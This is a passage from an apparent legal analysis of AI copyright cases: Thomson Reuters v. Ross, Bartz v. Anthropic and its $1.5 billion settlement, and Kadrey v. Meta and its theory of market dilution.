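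In September 2023 Bibas largely denied summary judgment. He thought a jury should decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use was fair, according to *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, an entry in the Knowing Machines research project's collection on AI training data. On transformative use, he considered the line of cases that includes Sega v. Accolade, a dispute over console games. He reasoned that Ross's copying would be transformative if its program had only studied language patterns in the headnotes to find quotations, but that the comparison with Sega would fail if the program had used the headnotes to reproduce the editors' creative work. The parties disagreed about which had happened, so the question needed a trial.

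Bibas postponed the trial in August 2024, days before it was due to start. He later wrote that he had gone back to the case materials and "realized that my prior summary-judgment ruling had not gone far enough". He invited both sides to argue the point again. His new opinion, issued on 11 February 2025, opened with the remark that "a wise man knows when he is wrong". In it he ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of the 2,830 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use.

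The evidence was largely the same in both rulings, but Bibas had changed his mind about how much of the dispute was factual. In 2023 he left it to a jury to decide how far each headnote overlapped with its opinion. In 2025 he held that the threshold for originality was so low that every headnote met it, even one that quoted the judge word for word. He likened the editor to a sculptor, who makes something original by choosing which parts of the marble to remove. He then compared the headnotes, memo questions and opinions himself to decide what Ross had copied. Where a question closely followed the headnote and was unlike the opinion, he concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

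He also changed his view of the Sega cases. In his new opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, he wrote that they concerned computer code and that the copying in them had been necessary to reach ideas that copyright doesn't protect. Ross didn't need to copy the headnotes, because it could have written its questions from the judicial opinions. It therefore no longer mattered exactly what the program had learned from the headnotes, which was the disputed fact he had wanted a jury to decide in 2023.

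Bibas split the four fair use factors evenly. Ross won the second because the headnotes were "not that creative", as quoted in a summary by the law firm Finnegan, and the third because none of the copied text reached the public. Thomson Reuters won the first and fourth, which count for most. Ross's purpose was commercial and much the same as Westlaw's, and its product competed in Westlaw's market. Bibas also found harm to a second market, for data to train legal AI tools, and thought it enough that such a market might exist. A few months later, both California judges refused to count lost training fees, so Bibas's ruling was the most favourable of the three to copyright owners on that point.

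Matthew Sag, a law professor, objected to how Bibas set aside the software cases. In the Supreme Court's Google v. Oracle, Google had copied part of the Java programming language's code so that programmers could use skills they already had. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, pointed out that other smartphones worked well without that code, so "necessary" can't have meant indispensable. He also thought Bibas should have addressed earlier decisions about plagiarism detection and scanning library books for text analysis, in which courts had allowed copying that didn't show readers any protected text. These are good objections to the reasoning on the first factor, but they weaken the result less, because Ross competed with Westlaw, while a plagiarism checker doesn't compete with student essays.

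Two months after the ruling, Bibas certified it for an early appeal. The law requires substantial ground for difference of opinion, and Bibas had changed his own mind in the case. He described both questions as "hard under existing precedent" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal*, 2026).

### The arguments on appeal

Ross framed the first question for the Third Circuit as whether anyone can own a short quotation or paraphrase of a judge's holding. It attacked Bibas's sculptor analogy in particular. In a brief that Law360 quoted, Ross argued that under Bibas's reasoning, a sentence has no copyright inside a judicial opinion but gains one when an editor lifts it out.

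Ross stressed in its fair use defense that it had taken little and that none of it had reached users. In its petition for the appeal, ROSS Intelligence (2025) put the share at 0.076% of Westlaw's more than 28 million headnotes, or over 21,000. The 2,243 headnotes covered by the ruling are about 0.008%. Outside groups also filed briefs, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and the American Library Association, according to the docket on ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

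Thomson Reuters replied in its brief that the headnotes plainly qualified for copyright and that Ross had copied them to build a commercial rival to Westlaw, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reuters Urges Third Circuit to Back Win Over AI Fair Use Claim* (2025). The argument avoided any general claim about AI. If the court saw Ross as an ordinary competitor, it could rule for Thomson Reuters without deciding whether training in general is fair.

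The Third Circuit's April 2026 decision in ASTM v. UpCodes gave Ross some unexpected help. UpCodes runs a searchable database of building codes and had republished technical standards that governments had incorporated into those codes. The court held that its fair use defence would probably succeed, even though it had copied the standards word for word, because it served a distinct purpose, telling people "only what the law is". Ross could make a similar argument about its own tool, which returned only court opinions. At the hearing on 11 June, Ross's lawyer began by asking the judges to reverse based on UpCodes alone. He also warned that Bibas's ruling put in question "the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit, 2026).

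After the hearing, the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2026) pointed out a weakness in the comparison. It noted that the owner of the standards had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market, whereas Thomson Reuters had concrete evidence against Ross. Ross also conceded at the hearing that "at some level" its product and Westlaw were the same to a user, and it struggled to explain why that did not defeat its defence.

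### The Third Circuit's opinion

The Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026, in an opinion by Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves that the court released the next day. She began by rejecting Ross's account of what was at stake, writing that the appeal was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", though it might appear to concern the future of legal AI. The court had to decide whether Thomson Reuters's material was original and whether a competitor's use of it was fair, and it could answer both questions with principles that predate the technology.

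The appeals court upheld Bibas's ruling on originality, but on a narrower ground. It held that the headnotes were original because the editors had decided which points of law mattered and how to express them. It did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a judge's exact words would be original, because none of the 2,243 headnotes at issue did so. Bibas had selected them partly because they differed from the opinions they summarised. His reasoning on verbatim headnotes, which compared the editor to a sculptor, was the part Ross had attacked most effectively, and it is therefore not the law of the circuit.

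Markus Brinsa, a commentator on AI governance, explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) that the first fair-use factor turned on the difference between how Ross used the headnotes and why. Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while Ross used them only to train a program, and the court accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference. But Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a tool for the same purpose, so its use was "minimally transformative, at best". It probably also hurt Ross that Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tool on the headnotes, which the court mentioned in its account of the case.

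Ross relied on two groups of precedents, and the court distinguished both. Google's search tool for scanned books served a different purpose from reading and could send readers to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted its customers to stop using Westlaw. In the software cases, from Sega to Google v. Oracle, the copying had been necessary. The court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Ross could have drawn its questions from ten million free opinions but used headnotes because they were quicker.

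The second factor slightly favoured Ross, since Thomson Reuters had published the headnotes and they were largely factual. On the third factor, the court disagreed with Bibas, who had asked how much of the copied text reached the public and found that none did. The appeals judges asked whether Ross had taken more than it needed. They found that it had, because the judicial opinions were freely available and the copying served no transformative purpose. Ross had copied only a tiny share of Westlaw's collection, but that was no defence because each headnote is a complete work in itself.

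The fourth factor favored Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a market substitute for Westlaw. Ross argued that the public would benefit from wider access to the law and that a ruling against it would hold back AI, but neither argument changed the outcome.

Brinsa also points to two footnotes. One describes how Ross tried to get into Westlaw. It sought to use the credentials of a law firm that had invested in it, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while posing as a solo lawyer, and another used a student account and hid that he worked for a competitor. The court said that good faith, to whatever extent it still matters in fair use, counted against Ross. The other footnote records that Ross did not dispute its responsibility for what LegalEase and the subcontractor had copied. That concession offers little reassurance to AI developers,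 most of whom buy some of their training data from contractors, but it isn't a holding because Ross never contested the point.

### Criticism of the ruling

Three days after the decision, the non-profit Authors Alliance published a response by Dave Hansen. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong and did "a disservice to fair use". Under the merger rule, if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright protects none of them, because protecting the words would give someone ownership of the idea.

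The merger doctrine is a serious problem for copyright in headnotes. There may not be many accurate ways to state a point of law in 800 characters, and Thomson Reuters narrows the choice further by instructing its editors to generally follow the court's language. If one publisher owns the natural short statement of a rule, everyone else has to work around it to state the same rule.

Bibas had rejected the merger defence in 2025, reasoning that there are many ways to express a point of law. The 2,243 headnotes give him some support, because they were worded differently from the opinions, so there were already at least two ways to make each point. This support is limited, since two is a small number and a judge's phrasing inside a long argument may not work as a summary. The court declined to rule on verbatim headnotes, which removes the critics' worst case, though a publisher can still claim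 copyright in a light paraphrase.

### What the ruling means for chatbots

Some coverage made the decision sound much broader than it was. The court held that one company's use of 2,243 headnotes to build a direct rival to their owner was not fair use. TechSpot's *training an AI on someone else's editorial work isn't fair use* (2026) turned that into a general rule, which the court did not adopt. Bibas had also limited his 2025 ruling, writing that "only non-generative AI is before me today".

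Copyright owners nevertheless saw much in the ruling that they could use. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance argued that the court's reasoning should worry the makers of generative models (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). World IP Review's *Why Thomson Reuters v Ross is no 'ordinary copyright case'* (2026) likewise predicted that plaintiffs and judges would reuse the court's framing of fair use in other disputes.

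The most useful part of the ruling for copyright owners is its treatment of training as a step towards a product. Developers often argue that training is transformative in itself because a program extracts statistical patterns and no person reads the copies. The Third Circuit instead considered the purpose of the finished product. Copyright owners could apply the same approach to a chatbot that summarises the news for people who would otherwise have read the newspaper, or to a music generator whose songs serve the same purpose as the recordings that trained it. Ross lost even though its engine, unlike these products, could not output protected text.

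But this approach depends on identifying the product's purpose, which was easy with Ross. A general-purpose model writes code, translates letters and explains tax forms, and few of those uses resemble the purpose of any given novel in its training data. A judge who compares purposes as the Third Circuit did could well find the training of such a model highly transformative. The market evidence would also differ. Law firms left Westlaw for Ross, while a novelist would have to show that readers use a chatbot in place of her books, or else rely on the theory of market dilution. Ross's case did not raise that theory because its engine produced no new works that could flood a market.

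The sentence about ease and necessity is harder to apply to a developer that needs billions of words of modern prose. Ross could have used the opinions themselves for free, but such a developer has no equally good free alternative. Publishers would answer that the developer could buy licences, and that avoiding the expense is only a form of ease. Developers would answer that nobody could license that much text. A court can't use the Ross opinion to choose between these arguments, because Ross never needed the headnotes.

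The Delaware court still has to decide the issues the partial judgment left open. The ordinary deadline for asking the Supreme Court to review the appeal is 28 December 2026, ninety days after the decision, though an extension or a request for rehearing can move it. Until a higher court intervenes, trial judges in the region have to apply the Third Circuit's reasoning instead of Bibas's. It covers fewer headnotes than his did, but developers can no longer rely on his lenient reading of the third factor. The first of those judges to rule on a chatbot will have to decide how much the outcome depended on Ross's aim of replacing the service it copied.

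## Bartz v. Anthropic: a trial ruling followed by a settlement

Four months after Judge Bibas ruled against Ross, Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California became the first judge to decide whether training a generative model on copyrighted books is fair use. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, had sued Anthropic in August 2024. On 23 June 2025 Alsup ruled that the training and the scanning of bought books were fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed to settle about two months later.

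### How Anthropic got its books

Alsup set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Anthropic, founded in January 2021, needed large amounts of text to train the models behind its chatbot, Claude. Alsup found that the company could have bought books but preferred to pirate them to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

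In early 2021 Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, which held 196,640 books. That June he took at least five million more files from the shadow library LibGen. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, a copy of another pirate site, Z-Library. Alsup found that the company knew the books were pirated. The total of more than seven million is a count of files and includes duplicates. Anthropic's expert looked for 82 popular titles and found most of them in all three collections.

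Anthropic's staff later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but the company kept the pirated copies. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had managed partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another supply. Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse. His team bought print books in bulk from distributors and retailers, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on this. Alsup gave the number of books only as "millions".

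All the files went into what the company called its research library, which it planned to keep forever. Hundreds of engineers could open the files, and they chose different subsets to train different models. The pirated books stayed there even after Anthropic decided not to train on them. In the *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup noted that the models took a "performance hit" without the pirated books, so Anthropic looked for equally good ones to buy.

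### The ruling on training

Alsup sorted the copying into three uses and applied the four fair use factors to each:

| Factor | Copies used for training | Bought books, scanned | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount taken | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
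| Market effect | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Judge Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative" because the models had mapped statistical relationships between fragments of text so that they could write new text. He assumed in the authors' favour that the models had memorised their books almost word for word. This did not change his conclusion, because Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the user, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given anyone a copy of their work. He wrote that they would have a different case if it had.

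The authors had argued that training Claude was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that people may have to pay to get a book, but nobody can charge them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing. Similarly, someone who memorised the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would not break copyright law.

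Alsup's comparison of models to human readers leaves out the copying. A person who learns from a novel doesn't copy it, but Anthropic copied each training book so many times that it said even estimating the number would be impractical. His conclusion therefore rests less on the comparison than on his view that copies nobody outside the company sees do authors no harm that the law recognises.

At the time, Bibas's ruling in Ross was the only other one on AI training. Alsup distinguished it briefly, on the grounds that Ross's tool wrote nothing new and competed with the service it had copied. He thought White v. West was a better comparison. In that 2014 case, a New York court found fair use when legal publishers copied lawyers' briefs. But the publishers were building searchable databases, which don't write anything either, so the case supports him less than he suggested.

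The amount copied also favoured Anthropic, although it had copied whole books and chosen them for the quality of their prose. The authors' best argument was that the company didn't need their books, and Alsup accepted that it could have trained without any books if it had spent more on staff writers, engineers and computing. He still found the copying reasonable, because a model needs billions of words and none of the authors' text had reached the public. The Third Circuit was stricter with Ross on this point in 2026.

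On market harm, the authors predicted that Claude would produce an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed this was true but compared their complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well, since those children may also write competing books. He wrote that the Copyright Act does not protect authors against competition. Judge Chhabria rejected the comparison two days later in Kadrey.

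The authors also said they were losing fees from a new market in training licences. Alsup assumed that such a market could develop but held that the law doesn't entitle authors to it. The authors' argument is close to circular, because a lost fee counts as harm only if the owner had a right to charge it, which depends on whether the use was fair. In Texaco, the Second Circuit had dealt with this problem by counting lost fees only where owners already had a workable way to sell licences. Alsup noted that another large technology company had soon made a licensing deal with a major publisher.

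### The rulings on bought and pirated books

Anthropic defended scanning as a necessary step towards training. Alsup accepted it for a narrower reason: each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed. The file took less space and was searchable, and nobody outside the company received it. He cited a remark by the trial judge in Texaco that copying journals onto microfilm to save space might be transformative. Publishers might have charged more for digital copies, but he held that copyright gives no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. By this reasoning, a company that scanned borrowed books and returned them would need another justification, because its scans would add copies instead of replacing them.

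Alsup found nothing in Anthropic's favour on the pirated library. Anthropic had paid nothing for books it could have bought, so the downloads displaced sales "copy for copy". Its lawyer conceded at the hearing that a researcher can't take any textbook for free just because it is for research. Alsup added that buying a book later would not cancel liability for the earlier download, although it might reduce the damages.

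### One use or several

The outcome depended on whether Alsup treated the copying as one use or several. Anthropic argued that it had copied books for a single use, training, and that this use also justified the earlier copies. If Alsup had agreed, the pirated downloads could have been fair use too. The authors argued that building a permanent library was a separate use.

Alsup had good authority for judging each use separately. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), a case about Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, the Supreme Court told judges to assess each use of a work by what the copier did with it. But the Court did not explain how to tell where one use ends and another begins when a company copies the same file several times. Anthropic's best precedent was *Sega v. Accolade*, in which the Ninth Circuit excused intermediate copies made while developing a lawful product.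 Alsup answered that Accolade had bought the game cartridges it copied and had copied them solely for that product. He also noted that Google's scanning project had begun with books libraries already owned.

The best evidence for Alsup's division was that Anthropic had kept books it never meant to train on and that engineers had made copies for other purposes. But the record was incomplete because Anthropic had handed over a spreadsheet showing what went into its training sets and then taken it back. Alsup held the missing information against the company.

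Alsup wrote that piracy would still be "inherently, irredeemably infringing" if a developer, unlike Anthropic, deleted the pirated books immediately after training on them. He added that he did not need to decide the case on that rule, so other judges can treat the remark as an aside. It is probably the part of his opinion that matters most to developers who used shadow libraries and kept no permanent collection.

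The stage of the case also limited what he decided. Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so Alsup accepted the authors' version of the disputed facts. He refused to rule for Anthropic on the pirated library and sent that part to trial. His language left little doubt that he considered the company liable, but he had not entered judgment against it.

To get an early ruling on fair use, Anthropic had dropped a plan to seek dismissal and asked permission to argue the defense before Judge Alsup considered a class action. It won on training, the issue that mattered most to its business, but the same opinion described the piracy in detail just as Alsup was deciding how many authors could sue over it.

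### Certifying the class

On 17 July 2025 Alsup certified a class covering books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. He refused to certify one for Books3 because its files contained too little information to identify titles and authors reliably. He also refused to certify one for the scanned books.

Anthropic argued that working out which books it had downloaded, and who owned each of them, would be extremely difficult. Alsup responded by pointing to a catalogue that Mann had downloaded along with the LibGen files. It listed each book's title, author and ISBN, the standard number that identifies a published edition. It also listed a hash value for each file, a short code computed from the contents, so either side could check whether a file matched its entry. Anthropic's expert found ten files in five million that contained no book. Complaints by LibGen's users suggested an error rate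 below one per cent, and the expert gave no estimate when asked whether the true rate was higher.

Ownership was harder because authors often transfer the right to publish to a company in return for royalties, and both can then have a claim. Alsup included both in the class and allowed one recovery per book, however many times Anthropic had copied it. He predicted that authors and publishers would rarely fight over the money because they were in business together. He cited his own "judgment and experience" for this, so his personal view had some influence on a ruling that created a very large class.

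The class covered only books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. The copyright also had to be registered within five years of publication, and either before the download or within three months of publication. Every member could therefore claim statutory damages. Many authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded were excluded because neither they nor their publishers had registered in time.

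Anthropic's lawyer Douglas Winthrop argued against a class on the ground that statutory damages exist to make it worthwhile for owners to sue individually, according to Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*. Alsup also rejected the argument that the potential damages were too large for a class action, JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025) reported. He cited Ninth Circuit precedent that refusing to certify a class for that reason would undermine the purpose of the class-action rules.

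After the order, Avery Williams, a litigator at McKool Smith, told The Recorder that the possible damages might soon motivate Anthropic to settle. Experts cited in Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025) spoke of a billion-dollar settlement if the authors won.

### The rush to trial

A party that loses on class certification can ask the appeals court for immediate review under Rule 23(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Unlike an appeal under § 1292(b), this doesn't require the trial judge's permission, though the appeals court may refuse. Anthropic petitioned the Ninth Circuit, but its prospects were uncertain because that court defers more to a judge who certifies a class than to one who declines to.

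Anthropic also needed more time, but in August Alsup refused to pause the case for an appeal. He had set the trial for 1 December 2025. Anthropic complained that Alsup, who was due to take inactive status and stop hearing cases, was rushing. His schedule was at least demanding. He gave Anthropic until noon on 1 August to provide the authors' lawyers with details of the pirated books, and gave the lawyers until noon on 1 September to file a complete list of the works in the class.

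The two sides signed a term sheet in August, before the list was due. Anthropic had earlier estimated its possible damages on the basis of five million different works, and even the ordinary minimum of $750 per work would have come to $3.75 billion. The Ninth Circuit had received all the written arguments on the petition but had not ruled, so Anthropic settled without learning whether the class would have survived an appeal. If Alsup had paused the case, Anthropic could have found out, so his control of the calendar probably affected the result as much as his view of the law did.

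### What the settlement costs

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The final list had 482,460 works, about one for every fifteen files the company had downloaded from the two libraries. Duplicates explain some of the difference and the registration requirement much of the rest. The average is:

$1,500,000,000 ÷ 482,460 works = $3,109 per work

The range of statutory damages for the same list shows how much room there was to bargain:

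| Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The settlement is about four times the ordinary minimum and 2% of the maximum. Many objectors thought the sum was too low because the maximum is so high. In the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that they had not weighed the risks of a trial. The authors could have lost, and a verdict of many billions might have run into constitutional limits on damages. She also cited Alsup's comment that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases.

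Owners will receive slightly more than the average for each work they claimed, because some works went unclaimed. Owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%, and the judge set aside about $122 million for lawyers' fees, expenses and administration. The blog Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduced a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan that put the payment after these costs at $3,127 for each claimed work. It would have been about $2,855 if owners had claimed every work.

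Many authors will get half of that, because trade books still under contract default to an equal split with the publisher. Bloomsbury told investors that the list included 14,087 of its titles, which would bring it roughly $21 million. Alsup was right that authors and publishers could share the money without widespread litigation, but some authors resent the terms.

### What the settlement covers

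Class members gave up their claims over what Anthropic did with the listed works as inputs before 25 August 2025, including downloading them and copying them for training. They kept any claims about Claude's output and about the company's later conduct. Anthropic got no licence for future training. Owners of books not on the list gave up nothing and can still sue, even if their books otherwise met the conditions.

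Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, along with copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It doesn't have to delete or retrain any model. One objector asked for that, but Judge Martínez-Olguín found that such requests went beyond the settlement.

The company also stated that no part of those two collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained some models on portions of both collections. Both can be true if those models were never released commercially. The company's statement doesn't cover Books3, but it conflicts with common descriptions of the case, including the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), which reported that the company used pirated copies to train Claude.

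### Approval, objections and appeals

Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 September 2025. After he took inactive status, the court randomly reassigned the case to Judge Martínez-Olguín, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. The judge who decided whether the settlement was fair had therefore not written the fair use ruling or the class certification that led to it. She heard objections at a hearing on 14 May 2026 and put off a decision, according to an Ars Technica article excerpted by the copyright blogger Currier (2026). She approved the settlement on 20 July.

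The court received 54 objections and comments, and the judge overruled all the objections. Owners of only 1,802 works, less than 0.4% of the list, had validly opted out in time. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that the people with the most substantial complaints were mostly outside the class. They included authors whose works were not registered in time and several Italian publishers. The judge held that they had no standing to object because the settlement did not affect their claims.

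She let the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells, opt out late. Esquivel had learned of the settlement the day after the deadline, could not read the English notice and then had a stroke. The judge refused the other late requests, including one from an entertainment lawyer to whom the administrator had sent several notices.

She made larger changes to the lawyers' pay. They first asked for $300 million, then for $187.5 million, and she awarded $101.6 million. She calculated this by multiplying the value of the hours they had worked or expected to work by 3.75. Authors Alliance calculated that the award came to about $2,953 an hour.

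Two of the three known appeals come from law firms that want a share of these fees, a pair that had represented publishers in the class and one other firm. Alsup had ruled that only the lawyers he appointed for the class could be paid from the fund. A class member filed the third appeal on 31 August, objecting to the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the fees. The court told the class member to refile it in the proper form. Writer Beware reported that the appeal could delay payments substantially.

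Even before anyone appealed, the class's lawyers expected no payments until at least the end of 2026, according to Pawlak (2026), writing for an association of textbook and academic authors. The lawyers planned to pay about 70% first and the rest later, because Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027.

### A ruling without review

None of the appeals to the Ninth Circuit concerns fair use. The court would be judging whether the settlement was fair to the class, and it could send the settlement back if the class member won. The settlement ended the authors' chance to challenge Alsup's ruling on training and Anthropic's chance to challenge his ruling on the pirated library. No higher court has approved or rejected his decision to treat these uses separately.

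The price of $3,000 a book has a clearer effect on later disputes. Alsup noted that it was about ten times the highest payment per book proposed in the Google Books settlement, which a judge had rejected. Rachel Geman, a lead lawyer for the class, called the settlement "just the start" on her firm Lieff Cabraser's page, *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*. About a hundred authors and publishers who opted out have since sued separately, so they must expect more money per book or want something other than money.

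Anthropic paid $3,000 a book to end claims over registered works that it had taken from pirate sites, with a trial little more than three months away. The figure is not the cost of training on a book, because under Alsup's ruling a developer that buys a book, scans it and trains on it owes the author nothing more, even if it bought the book used. A company that used the same pirate sites can expect authors' lawyers to start from $3,000 a book, but it may be able to negotiate a lower figure if its judge has not certified a class.

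## Kadrey v. Meta: a second judge in the same court disagrees

Two days after Judge Alsup's ruling in Bartz, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court reached the same result on training in a suit by thirteen authors against Meta, but for very different reasons. Chhabria took seriously the fear of competing books, which Alsup had dismissed, and wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in most cases. Meta won because the authors had presented almost no evidence of harm from competing books.

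### How Meta got its books

Most of the thirteen plaintiffs are well-known fiction writers. The group includes Junot Díaz and Andrew Sean Greer, both Pulitzer Prize winners, and the comedian Sarah Silverman, who sued over a memoir. Their complaint concerned Llama, a family of language models that Meta lets people download for free, with some restrictions.

Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, described how Meta obtained the books it used to train its Llama models. About two-thirds of the data for the first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages. Meta's researchers wanted more books because they are long, well written and consistent in style, which helps a model handle long stretches of text. Meta at first meant to pay for them, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. But authors, not publishers,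 generally held the right to license books for AI training. Some publishers never replied, and only one named a price.

In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen to see whether its books would improve Llama, intending to license them or similar works if they did. In spring 2023, after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on the pirated copies. Staff found that LibGen already held most of the works that certain publishers could license, and Meta ended its licensing talks with them. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries. In all, Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books.

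Llama could repeat very little of the plaintiffs' books. Meta had trained its models further to stop them from reciting memorised text, and its expert tested them with prompts designed to draw that text out. No model produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books, which is at most 0.05% of a 100,000-word novel. The plaintiffs' expert got the Llama model that recited most readily to produce that many in 60% of her tests, but she conceded that it could not reproduce any significant percentage of a book.

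### The ruling for Meta

Meta had proposed that Chhabria decide fair use for the thirteen authors first and consider certifying a class only afterwards. This saved Meta the cost of litigating class certification, but it also meant that a win would bind only those thirteen authors, and every other author could still sue.

Chhabria mostly agreed with Alsup on the first and third fair use factors. He found Meta's use highly transformative because people read novels for entertainment or education, and use Llama to edit emails, translate text and write code. Several plaintiffs had testified that they used chatbots for recipes, tax advice and research. Chhabria accepted that Meta had reason to copy entire books, because a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one.

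On the second factor, the nature of the work, Meta cited Sega v. Accolade to argue that it had copied the books only to get statistical facts about language. Chhabria answered that those facts concern word choice, word order and syntax, which are how an author expresses an idea. Google's search tool for scanned books would work just as well on gibberish, but a language model needs good prose. The second factor had little effect on the result, but this point later helped him answer one of Meta's main arguments about competition.

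Chhabria considered market harm, the fourth fair use factor, the most important. When a use is as transformative as Meta's, he wrote, a copyright owner generally has to win decisively on that factor to win the case. The plaintiffs argued that Llama could output snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of training fees. He called both arguments "clear losers", because a 50-word snippet would not substitute for a book and the claim to lost fees was circular.

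### How market dilution works

Chhabria considered market dilution a far more promising argument, though the authors had mentioned it neither in their complaint nor in their own request for summary judgment. The argument is that training a model on copyrighted books makes it better at producing long, readable text, and people then use it to produce books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. Some readers buy those books instead of human-written ones, or never find the human-written ones because online shops are so crowded. Authors earn less and some stop writing, which is what copyright exists to prevent.

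A hypothetical example from one genre illustrates what an author would have to prove. Suppose readers buy a million romance e-books a year, spread evenly over 2,000 titles by human authors. Each title sells 500 copies and earns its author $2 a copy, or $1,000. If machine-written romances then take a quarter of the sales and readers buy no more books than before, each title by a human author sells 375 copies and earns its author $750.

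The authors could blame only part of the $250 on the copying. Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with a world in which developers trained their models without copyrighted books, since those models could write books too. Suppose such a model wrote duller romances and took only 5% of sales. Each human title would then sell 475 copies and earn $950. The copying would account for the difference between $950 and $750, which is $200 a title, or $400,000 a year across the genre.

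Chhabria expected the harm to vary by author and type of work. He doubted that AI-generated books would hurt the market for Agatha Christie's novels, but thought they could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He also expected more harm to the markets for news articles, images and gardening guides than to the market for memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

The theory had official backing by the time he ruled. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released on 9 May 2025, treats market dilution as a separate harm alongside lost sales and lost licensing. The Office also argued that a model can damage a creator's market by imitating a style, even if its output resembles no particular work. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed out in its summary, *US Copyright Office Releases Long Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*,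 that neither idea appears in the Copyright Act or in controlling case law.

Chhabria probably did not get the theory from the Office. At the hearing on 1 May, eight days before the Office's report appeared, he repeatedly asked whether AI output could flood the market, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). His opinion cites a 2024 article by Matthew Sag, the law professor who later criticised Judge Bibas's ruling in Ross. Sag had described the harm, which he called indirect substitution, and argued that it should not count.

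### Objections and replies

Meta and the law professors who supported it agreed with Sag that a model's output harms an author in the legal sense only if it copies the author's expression. They argued that copyright gives nobody a monopoly on romance or gardening, and that a person who has read a hundred romances may publish a competing one. Chhabria replied that the Supreme Court's test is whether the new work substitutes for the old one. A reader who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one has made that substitution, even if the two books share no text.

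His choice of comparison also addresses the worry about monopolies. Under his theory, an author can object only to the harm that comes from copying her books, so anyone could still flood the market using a model trained on public-domain or licensed books.

Meta also argued that competition from lawful works is legitimate, again citing Sega. Chhabria replied that Accolade's games gained nothing from the creative parts of Sega's code, whereas training on good books helps a model write better ones. He called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren "inapt" because teaching children to write does not give one person the means to produce countless competing books.

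Meta's final objection was that dilution had never made a difference in a fair use case. Chhabria explained this by the facts of the older cases, in which courts had compared an original with one new work, or with a tool that could at most show people the original. Courts could ignore the few sales that one similar novel takes from another, but a model can generate millions of such novels.

This argument from scale is the least settled part of the theory. Under the fourth factor, courts consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, so a judge can add up small harms. But Chhabria didn't say how large the total must be, so his opinion offers no way to tell whether the loss in the romance example, about a fifth of what authors would otherwise have earned, is too much.

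### The evidence the authors lacked

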